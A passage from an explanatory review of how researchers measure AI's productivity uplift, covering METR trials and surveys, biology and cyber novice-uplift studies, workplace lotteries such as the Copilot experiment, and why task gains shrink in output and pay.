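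The gap widens as the speedup grows. In METR's second example, AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, and the three figures become 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people take on only because AI has made it quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the underlying model, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The three figures may not keep this order if people misjudge where AI helps them, as developers did in early 2025.

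A developer who withholds a job that takes two hours with AI and 20 without might never have considered doing it before agents existed, in which case counting it as 18 hours saved would exaggerate what AI is worth. In the earlier example, the 22% average is right for the tasks that developers now want to do, but the gain in value could be smaller. A trial that misses the withheld tasks probably measures something closer to the uplift on the tasks developers did before agents, which is too low. Even if everyone took part and withheld nothing, it would still be unclear which of these figures should count as the uplift.

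### Asking people, or watching them

Questionnaires avoid the main cause of refusal, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. Their median estimate of how much AI sped up their tasks was 3 times, while the medians for three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect the speed estimate to be higher if people think of their new tasks when asked about speed.

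There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Two of the value questions should have given nearly equivalent results but didn't. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value measures. METR could inspect public output from two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the early-2025 result, although they may have overreacted to it or done different work.

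Surveys have participation bias too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. A trial that forbids AI puts off enthusiasts, while a survey about AI may well attract them, so the two methods could be biased in opposite directions.

The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets much of the benefit. It suggests giving the answers real consequences by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. This could also help with recruitment, because people who refuse to work without AI for $50 an hour would state how much pay they would accept.

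Observation requires even less cooperation. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. But the estimates were rough, and for the typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the implied time saving as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

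The gap between output and value can be large. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research pieces, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied a more than twofold uplift for individual researchers.

In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks with privileged access to Anthropic, studying whether AI was speeding up research there. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much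 of it had several plausible interpretations. The faster pace is also not the same as uplift, because factors other than AI assistance can change how fast models improve.

### Changing the experiment

Three of METR's proposals keep randomization. One is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Developers who won't give up AI for months may agree to do so for a few days, and researchers can check on them closely enough to prevent most dropouts. But participants could still put off the tasks where AI helps most until the following week.

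Another option is to assign AI to developers instead of to tasks, so each person has it for all of their work or none of it. Developers then don't have to guess which tasks they will have to do without AI. Those in the AI group can also reorganize their work around it, which they can't do when AI is assigned task by task. METR expects more developers to refuse to take part under this design, since those in the other group would have to do all of their work by hand. The design also has less statistical power. With 57 developers, researchers would be comparing 28 people with 29, and differences in skill between them would no longer cancel out.

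The third is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks and all try to produce the same thing. This makes the study less realistic. Becker and colleagues had chosen developers' own tasks because earlier experiments with artificial ones, such as building a very basic web server, revealed little about ordinary work.

METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, gave participants a fixed task. They had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. METR counted only active human time, which excludes the hours when an agent works alone.

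Everyone in the pilot had a capable AI, so nobody had the usual reason to refuse, which is having to work without one. But the pilot measured the advantage of one model over another on a single task, so its result can't be compared with the 19% slowdown of early 2025, which was measured by comparing work with AI to work without it.

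## Fixing the AI system, the user's skill and the comparison

In METR's pilot, both groups had access to AI, but people with the newer model worked much faster. A trial's result therefore applies to a particular model. It also depends on what the control group has, how well participants use AI and what they expect from it. All of these can change during a trial.

### Models that change during a study

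An AI company can update a model at any time, often without announcing it. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was designing a hacking study when a public model began refusing more requests, though its name stayed the same. The study's researchers could no longer access the earlier version.

Suppose an assistant adds two tasks a week and a new version adds four. If the provider switches everyone to the new version halfway through an eight-week trial, the average uplift is three tasks a week. That figure correctly measures the effect of access to the product over those eight weeks, including the update, but not the effect of either version. Researchers who know the date of the switch can also analyse the two halves separately, although the later figure will include the benefit of four weeks' practice.

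Suppose the provider instead gives the new version only to the heaviest users, who make up half of the treatment group, from the first day. Without AI, these users would finish 10 tasks a week and the other half 6, so the control group averages 8. The average uplift is again three tasks, but researchers who don't know about the split will attribute all three to the old version. Even if they know, they can't separate the versions' effects by comparing each half with the whole control group. Users of the new version average 14 tasks and users of the old one 8, so the new version seems to add six tasks and the old one none.

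*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners. The whole AI group received GPT-5 at the 28th of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 at the 35th. Because everyone started together, the comparison between the groups stayed fair, but it measures access to the leading models of that summer rather than to any one of them. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable because one task opened only at session 23. The AI group had GPT-5 for 12 of that task's 17 sessions, a much larger share than for the earlier tasks.

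Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, added Claude Opus 4 halfway through collecting data, and about six of the 57 participants (11%) used it. The researchers found no significant effect on the results, but this check could have missed a large difference because so few people used the model and they had chosen it themselves.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want companies to guarantee researchers a frozen version of the AI system, with an exact label, for the length of a study. The guarantee has to cover the safety filters and connected tools as well as the model. Hong and colleagues, for example, used models without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous content, so their trial doesn't directly measure what a beginner would get from a public product with those filters.

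Freezing the models lets readers know which ones the result describes, but the models become outdated. The trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR's developers had been using in early 2025.

### What the control group has instead

Programmers had software that completed lines of code before they had Copilot, as one interviewee reminded Paskov and colleagues. Copilot's uplift was therefore always an uplift over some other tool. Suppose 60% of beginners complete a task with a new model:

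| What the control group has | Success in the control group | Success with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 35% | 60% | +25 points |
| Last year's AI model | 52% | 60% | +8 points |
| A human expert to consult | 68% | 60% | −8 points |

All three figures are correct. A company deciding whether to release the model needs something close to the second, because last year's model would remain available either way. A laboratory considering replacing its adviser with a chatbot needs the third.

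Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large change, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If success rose from 35% to 44%, 52% and 60% over three releases, no release would have added more than nine points. A company that acted only on uplifts above ten points would never act, even though success had risen by 25 points.

A fixed reference date keeps the comparison from shifting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, it compares the company's researchers with their own 2024 baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses 2021 for biological and chemical risk. A fixed date shows how much AI has added in total, but not how much a particular release contributed.

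It is also hard to recreate the conditions of 2021. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, on both the devices and the network. They also let the control group read forums but not post questions, although anyone could post in 2021. Even a perfect block can't remove what participants have already learned from chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and better than experts on three of four benchmarks, but often worse than the same models working alone. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison with experts partly reflects the difference in time.

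### Skill with AI

An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can therefore admit only applicants who test as skilled users, group people by skill before the draw, or train everyone.

Suppose half of the applicants are practised users who would gain 20 percentage points from AI, and the other half would gain 4. A trial that admitted only practised users would show an uplift of 20 points, which is right for people like them but too high for all applicants. If researchers instead hold a separate draw within each half, the treatment and control groups will contain the same share of practised users. The trial then measures the overall uplift of 12 points as well as the uplift for each half.

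The separate figures for practised and unpractised users each rest on half of the participants, so their margins of error are about 1.4 times as wide as the margin on the overall uplift. The margin on the difference between them is twice as wide as the overall one, so measuring that difference as precisely as the overall uplift takes four times as many people. The difference also wouldn't prove that practice helps, because practised users may be keener or better educated. To learn what practice does, researchers would have to assign it at random.

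Training everyone reduces the differences between participants, but it changes the population the result describes. If a course raised the unpractised half's gain from 4 points to 10, the trial would find an uplift of 15 points, which applies only to people with similar training. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course in using AI before the draw, so the course couldn't create a difference between the groups.

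People still differed widely in how they used the AI after those four hours. Some people in the AI group hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them see what had gone wrong. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. This is only weak evidence that skill doesn't help, because the estimate was imprecise and people who are stuck may ask more questions.

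One interviewee complained that people often confuse what users can do with AI now with what they could do after a few years of practice. An ordinary trial measures the first. To get closer to the second, researchers could give the treatment group several months of practice on harmless tasks before the trial task, and give the control group as much practice with a search engine. Even this would miss the tools that other companies may later build on top of a model. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, suspects that trials may underestimate real-world ability for the same reasons, but he wrote in an essay for METR that nobody yet knows whether they underestimate or overestimate it.

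### Expectations and sham AI

To find out how much it matters that participants know they have AI, researchers have told people that an AI is helping them when there is none.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. People who believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to them expected to do better, and afterwards still thought they had done better. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this may only be because good solvers expect to do well.

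Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found that a sham AI slightly improved performance. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen, once with a supposed AI adjusting the pace and once without. With the sham AI they responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611, and 90.1% of their answers were correct instead of 89.4%. Having done the task once before made a bigger difference to response time, 23 milliseconds. The researchers had told half of the participants that the AI had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress, but on average these people still expected to do better with it. A warning that the tool may not work is therefore unlikely to remove such expectations.

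The newest experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), found no effect on performance. In it, 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which the researchers described as AI-assisted in two of the three rounds. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while speed and accuracy barely changed. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect like the one Kloft and colleagues found.

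These results suggest that expectations alone don't produce large gains on short, simple tasks. They are weaker evidence about a trial that lasts weeks, in which a hopeful participant can try again after a failure and a discouraged one can give up.

Sham AI doesn't work in a chatbot trial, because participants would notice that it wasn't answering their questions. Researchers could instead give the control group an older model, without telling participants in either group which model they have. Both groups would then expect help from AI, but the trial would measure the new model's advantage over the old one (8 points in the table above) rather than the 25-point uplift over a search engine.

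Von Felten and colleagues also recommend measuring expectations. In weeks 2 and 8, Hong and colleagues asked participants about AI's usefulness. Over that time the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is no sign that one tried harder, although people may misjudge their own effort.

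Hong and colleagues also hid participants' group assignments from the people who assessed the results. Participants submitted samples under code names, two couriers collected them, and staff tested samples from both groups together. This prevents graders from favouring one group, but it can't change how participants behaved before they handed in their work. Blinding is harder when the result is a piece of writing, since graders may recognize a chatbot's style.

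Whether researchers should try to remove expectation effects depends on what they want to know. If AI makes people confident enough to attempt a hard task, that is a real consequence of giving them access, but researchers can learn little from it about the quality of the model's advice.

### Trials that take longer than the models last

Righetti reports that four frontier models launched while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and needed four dedicated staff for more than a year. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since some leading biology benchmarks cost a similar amount. By his figures, one cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but he notes that models now outgrow most benchmarks within months.

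Righetti suggests running trials about every six months, and more often over time, rather than for every release, because AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trials would check whether the quicker benchmark tests can be trusted between trials. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a similar combination of fast tests and "periodic deeper dives".

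The proposal is affordable, as two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. But a team that needs over a year for one trial can't run two a year, so the plan requires several teams or much faster work. Righetti expects later trials to go faster because much of the design now exists. Even at two trials a year, researchers would have only four results after two years to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Some may be inconclusive, as the laboratory trial was on its main outcome. Using the same tasks each time would let researchers combine results and spot trends sooner.

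For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti briefly suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining as new models appear. The trial would have to keep randomly assigning some of the newcomers to the control group. Suppose that 20% of people who join in spring succeed without AI and 30% with it, while in autumn 30% succeed without AI and 45% with it. The uplift has risen from 10 points to 15. Comparing the autumn AI group with the spring control group would give 25 points, because it would also count the 10-point improvement that occurred without AI.

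Part of the rise from 10 points to 15 could still come from newcomers who are more skilled with AI. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some of the autumn group the spring model, if the company had kept a frozen copy.

The larger difficulty is that few people would use each model. If 12 people joined each week and half of them got AI, a model that stayed the newest for eight weeks would reach only 48 people, and each would need weeks to finish the tasks. A continuous trial would therefore be better at tracking a trend over several models than at judging the latest one.

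Righetti says the six-monthly plan requires releases to be reversible to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says this reasoning fails if a company can't undo the release, if too much is at stake in the meantime, or if the next trial is too far away. Releasing a model that anyone can download isn't reversible, because its developer can't recall the copies.

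Even a closed model meets it only in part, because a company that withdraws access can't take back what users have already learned or made. The delay can also be longer than the six months between trials. Participants in the laboratory trial started work on 26 June 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Unless the researchers warned its developer earlier, a model released on the first day would have been in use for almost eight months before the developer learned the results. New safeguards can also take months to build, so Righetti urges companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are needed.

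## What randomized access has shown at work

Most randomized trials of AI at work measure how well or how fast people do a task that the researchers chose. Employers care more about sales, and employees about hours and pay, but few trials have measured these. In general, the closer an outcome is to money, the smaller the measured effect has been. Nearly all of these trials tested chatbots and writing assistants from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence about how gains on a task carry over into a job than about how much today's AI agents can add.

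### Set tasks

In 2023, Noy and Zhang published an early experiment in which 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports in its review of earlier work that ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations. If both follow a bell curve, an average writer with ChatGPT would write better than about 67% of people without it and faster than about 80%.

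The pilot trial in the AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* covered a wider range of work. Researchers gave 500 people from an online panel tasks based on four activities found in every British occupational group, and randomly chose who could use a leading model from early 2025. On average, people with AI scored 25% more points and earned 61% more points per minute. These figures imply that they took about 22% less time (1.25 ÷ 1.61 = 0.78). The institute found no statistically significant difference in time, but a trial this small could easily miss one.

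The results also varied by task. AI raised quality by 22% when people monitored a process and by 23% when they drafted technical specifications, but it didn't save time on either. When people explained information to others, AI cut the time by 42% without improving quality. It made no significant difference to planning and prioritizing work. The institute calls all these estimates preliminary.

AI makes the work worse on some tasks. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, reports an experiment with 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company. Those with AI were faster on all three tasks. Their work was better when they had to package existing knowledge or create something new, but worse when they had to acquire knowledge. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that public-sector staff with AI answered questions about documents 34% faster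 and 17% better, but their answers to a data-analysis task were 12% worse and took about as long.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks that suited the model, and worked 25.1% faster on them, than consultants without it. On a task beyond the model's abilities, they were less likely to reach the right answer. Both kinds of task can look equally hard to a person, so a trial that includes only tasks suited to AI overstates what workers will gain when they have to decide for themselves where to use it.

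### Work beyond people's training

AI may also let people do work they couldn't do before. Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (October 2026) with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Within each school, they randomly assigned apprentices to receive a ChatGPT Pro account or to work without the internet. The apprentices did one task from their curriculum and two that required skills beyond it. AI raised scores on the two harder tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points, and by up to 44 points across all three, which roughly doubled performance.

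The control group had no internet access, as in the apprentices' official exams, so the trial measures uplift over unaided work. A control group with a search engine would probably have done better.

Part of the gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have left a task blank. Suppose AI raises the share who submit an answer from 60% to 90%, and the average score on submitted answers from 50 to 60. Counting blanks as zero, the average score rises from 30 to 54, although submitted answers improved by only 10 points. Brosch and colleagues found that both the submission rate and scores on submitted answers rose. Comparing only submitted answers is less reliable, because AI changed who submitted them. If it mainly encouraged weaker apprentices to submit answers, that comparison understates how much AI improved the answers.

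Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave BCG consultants data-science tasks that GPT-4 could not solve alone. Most of the consultants said they had no coding experience. The treatment group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a 20-minute lesson in using it. The control group got an equally long lesson on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. With ChatGPT, consultants scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. On coding and statistics, those who already had some coding skills matched professional data scientists working without AI, but they did not on prediction.

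The trial involved 986 consultants, but its main sample is 573, and only 487 submitted work. If the two groups dropped out at different rates, the true gains could be larger or smaller than reported.

After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found no evidence that the treatment group did better, so the consultants' new abilities seem to have depended on having the tool. The treatment group was also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

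Other trials suggest that people keep some of what they gain. When tested without AI, the German apprentices who had used it understood the material at least as well as the others. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve in late 2025, some of them with a GPT-4.1 assistant. On follow-up questions without the assistant, less-educated people who had used it scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, roughly a seventh of their gain on the task itself.

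These tests all took place right after the task, so they show little about skills months later. Brosch and colleagues cite a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. AI helped junior lawyers most while they had it, but afterwards only senior lawyers did better unaided work. An employer could therefore get good work from juniors with AI for years without them becoming better lawyers.

### A day of product development

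The experiment in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, used real business problems. Between May and July 2024, 791 commercial and research staff at Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company, spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool that ran on GPT-4. Experts rated each proposal without knowing which condition it came from. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of people who worked alone without AI, with standard errors in brackets.

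| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.37 (0.11) |
| In pairs | 0.24 (0.12) | 0.39 (0.12) |

People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI did only about 0.15 standard deviations better than pairs without it. If AI had no effect on pairs, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

The people with AI also had an hour of training in how to prompt it, so the trial measured the combined effect of the AI and the training. Their proposals were more than twice as long, at roughly 890 words for individuals with AI and 380 for those without. Longer proposals may impress judges, or let them guess which ones were written with AI even when nobody tells them.

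Each participant or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. The ideas chosen by people with AI were still better, because their ideas were better on average. But the experts rated proposals, before most of the work needed to turn them into products and sell them.

### Email, meetings and documents

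*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports on the largest workplace lottery, which followed 7,137 employees of 66 large firms in their usual jobs between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draft and summarize text inside the email, meeting and document programs they already used. The firms kept the assignment in place for six months and didn't tell people which tasks to use Copilot for. The outcomes were measured from software logs.

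| | Average before | Effect of a licence (standard error) | Effect of regular use (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 (0.19) | −3.56 (0.44) |
| Weekly hours in video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.11) |
| Weekly hours in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 (0.10) | +0.24 (0.21) |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 (0.02) | +0.07 (0.05) |
| Hours from start to completion of a shared document | 288 | −42 (16) | −73 (28) |

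The second column is the intention-to-treat effect and the third is a complier effect, where "use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The headline saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time, comes from the third column. That estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. More than 90% of people with a licence tried Copilot at least once, so the average saving across everyone who used it at all was about 1.4 hours a week.

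The estimate of time saved on email is precise and consistent. People with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before, spent less time on email outside working hours, and had longer stretches without email during the day. The evidence on documents is weaker. People with Copilot finished shared documents sooner but did not complete significantly more documents overall.

The logs can't show what people did with the time they saved, because they don't record the content of the work or what happened outside Microsoft's programs. Some people may have done more of their main job, and others may have gone home earlier.

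Meeting time hardly changed on average, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that meeting time increased significantly at some firms and decreased significantly at just as many. They suggest that better meeting summaries could lead people either to skip meetings or to move more work into them.

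The researchers' main explanation is that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings or divide up work differently. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. If this explanation is right, people with more such colleagues should have changed more, but the researchers found no significant difference. This was a weak test, because even in the half of the sample whose colleagues had more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

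A study without a lottery estimated larger effects. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare Microsoft 365 users before and after they adopted AI. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions such as creating content in Word rose by 21.2%, and communication actions rose by 7.1%. The estimates may be larger because the tool has improved since the lottery, or because some people adopted AI just as their work changed, for example when they started a job that involves more writing. More actions in Word also don't necessarily mean more finished work.

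### Output, revenue and profit

The number of problems solved per hour captures most of a customer-support agent's job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more. The company did not randomize access, so these figures rely on the assumption that agents with and without the assistant would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which makes them less reliable than results from a lottery. Solving problems faster doesn't increase the number of customers who have them, so the company profits mainly if it can employ fewer agents or keep more customers.

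Few randomized trials have measured profit directly. In one that did, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Cruces and colleagues report that the adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained, while those with struggling businesses lost. A business owner who follows bad advice can lose money, whereas the worst outcome in most laboratory tasks is a low score. Profit also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to advice, so a trial can miss a moderate average effect.

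Software is one of the few fields where researchers can measure several stages of production at once. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarizes a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who compared developers with and without AI tools but did not randomize access. Coding activity was up to 180% higher with AI, the number of projects 50% higher and the number of releases 30% higher. App stores received more new releases, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. The researchers attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human bottlenecks, because AI helps most with writing code and people still do much of the work that follows.

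Usage figures measure value less directly than any of these. When the Chinese medical-device company halved its quota for AI queries, Gong and colleagues estimated only a small, statistically insignificant change in work-related queries that weren't repeats, so the fall in usage figures reflected little loss of useful AI use.

### Hours, pay and jobs

Most evidence on pay comes from administrative records, without random assignment. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that the spread of chatbots in Danish workplaces had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. According to Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail*, they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to a decade of employment records. They compared workers at firms that encouraged chatbots with workers at firms that ignored or banned them. These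 firms may differ in other ways, but pay records are more reliable than people's estimates of their own productivity.

Rowe (2025) reports in *Study*, a news report on the Danish research, that chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time. That is a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, close to the 1.3 hours that a Copilot licence saved on email. Saving an hour a week is useful, but an employer may not notice it, let alone raise wages because of it.

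Employment may be changing more than pay. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), an American study since updated, ranks occupations by how much their exposure to AI has grown as the technology has improved. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most and rose by about 3% in the quarter where it grew least. The number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by 15% in the first group and rose by 2% in the second.

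This fits the idea that AI is reducing demand for beginners, but other explanations are possible. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and many of their jobs are highly exposed to AI. Such figures do include displacement, though, which a lottery within one company misses. The Danish and American results can both be true, since a company can stop hiring juniors without changing the pay or hours of its current staff.

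### How a large gain becomes a small one

Even a perfect tool has a limited effect if it helps with only part of a job. If a task takes up a share p of the working week, and AI makes people s times as fast at it, their total output can rise by at most

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) − 1

as long as they keep doing everything in the same proportions. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose writing takes up 20% of an employee's week and AI doubles the speed of writing. Output can then rise by 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) − 1, or 11%. Even if AI made writing instantaneous, the limit would be 25%.

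Suppose the employee uses AI for only 40% of the writing, which is 8% of the week. The possible increase falls to about 4%. If half the saved time goes into more work, output rises by about 2%. If the employer passes on a quarter of that gain, pay rises by 0.5%.

| Outcome | Gain in the example | Studies that measure something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the task | 100% | AI Security Institute; Klier |
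| Time freed for other work, as possible extra output | 4% | *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* |
| Actual output | 2% | The customer-support and software-release studies |
| Pay | 0.5% | The Danish study |

A pay study can therefore find no effect even when AI produces a large gain on a task. The numbers in the example are invented, but the second step resembles the Copilot lottery, where people with a licence used the tool in 41% of weeks on average. That average ranged from 6% to 75% across firms, so the same licence could be worth far more to one employer than to another.

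The formula can also roughly reproduce the software results. If writing code took up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, developers could make 30% more releases. An ordinary bottleneck is therefore enough to turn a 180% increase in coding speed into a 30% increase in releases. But nobody has shown that the true share is 36%, and some of the extra code may have been of little use.

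Extra output can also lose value before it affects anyone's pay. If every app developer releases 30% more apps but people have no more time to use them, the average app will have fewer users. If all consultants write reports faster, competition may push down the price of a report, and clients will get most of the benefit. An employee's pay depends on what other employers would offer, and a skill that everyone can get from a cheap subscription adds little to anyone's bargaining power.

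Some gains don't fit the formula, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work. It misses the gain when an apprentice becomes able to do a network engineer's task, for example. Companies may also redesign jobs around AI over several years, which a six-month trial with one licence per team can't capture. The small effects on hours and pay therefore reflect how people used chatbots in the first few years, and could be a poor guide to what happens once agents take over whole stages of production.

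### Whether weaker workers gain most

Many trials have found that AI helps weaker workers most. Among the BCG consultants whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied, those who started in the lower half improved by about 43% with AI and those in the upper half by 17%. Less experienced developers in the Copilot coding trials also gained more than their colleagues. Percentages can exaggerate such differences because weaker workers start from a lower level. On a ten-point scale, going from 3 to 4.3 is a 43% improvement and going from 6 to 7 is a 17% one, though the gains in points are similar (1.3 and 1).

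The Argentine experiment avoids this problem by measuring both groups in the same units. AI raised the scores of less-educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more-educated people by 0.83. The gap fell by three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. Scores with AI still varied widely, so the gap did not narrow merely because everyone reached the maximum. The more-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may explain why a gap remained.

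In other studies, stronger performers benefited more. In Kenya, weaker businesses lost while stronger ones gained, and in a university debating competition that Cruces and colleagues cite, AI helped the more able debaters most. The Procter & Gamble experiment found no clear difference by experience. Among staff working alone, those who regularly developed products gained 0.43 standard deviations from AI and those who rarely did gained 0.32, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

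*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI teaching materials that experts had checked, offers an explanation. Weaker workers gain most when the AI supplies expertise they lack, or when its answers on the task are reliably good. The customer-support assistant, for example, was trained on the conversations of the company's best agents. When users have to judge which advice to follow, people with better judgement gain more. The Kenyan entrepreneurs got open-ended advice, and an inexperienced owner could easily pick the wrong suggestion.

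This explanation fits most of the results, partly because it came after them. Noy and Zhang's writers also had to decide what to accept from ChatGPT, yet the weaker ones gained most, so the reliability of the AI's output may matter more than who judges it. Klier's experiment supports this within a single group of workers. AI narrowed the spread of quality on the two tasks where it improved the work, mainly by helping weaker performers, and widened the spread on the task where it made the work worse. A more direct test would randomly give some people an AI's raw suggestions and others only the suggestions an expert had approved, then compare how much weaker and stronger workers gained in each group.

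"Weaker" can also mean less skilled with AI, and these people tend to gain less. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. Skill in questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The least skilled users gained little or did worse. Among the German apprentices, Brosch and colleagues found generally larger gains for those whose self-rated AI skills were above the median, and no consistent difference by earlier education. Neither study randomized skill with AI, so the skilled users may have differed in other ways.

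Beginners may not gain most in the labour market even where they gain most on a task. If a beginner with AI can do the work of an experienced employee, a company could hire more beginners because they are cheaper, or it could give AI to its experienced staff and hire nobody. The fall in young Americans' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fits the second possibility, but a lottery could test it more directly. Researchers could randomly choose which of a company's offices receive AI, then track how many beginners each office hires over the next few years and what it pays them.

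## Stand-in tasks, rare successes and sample size

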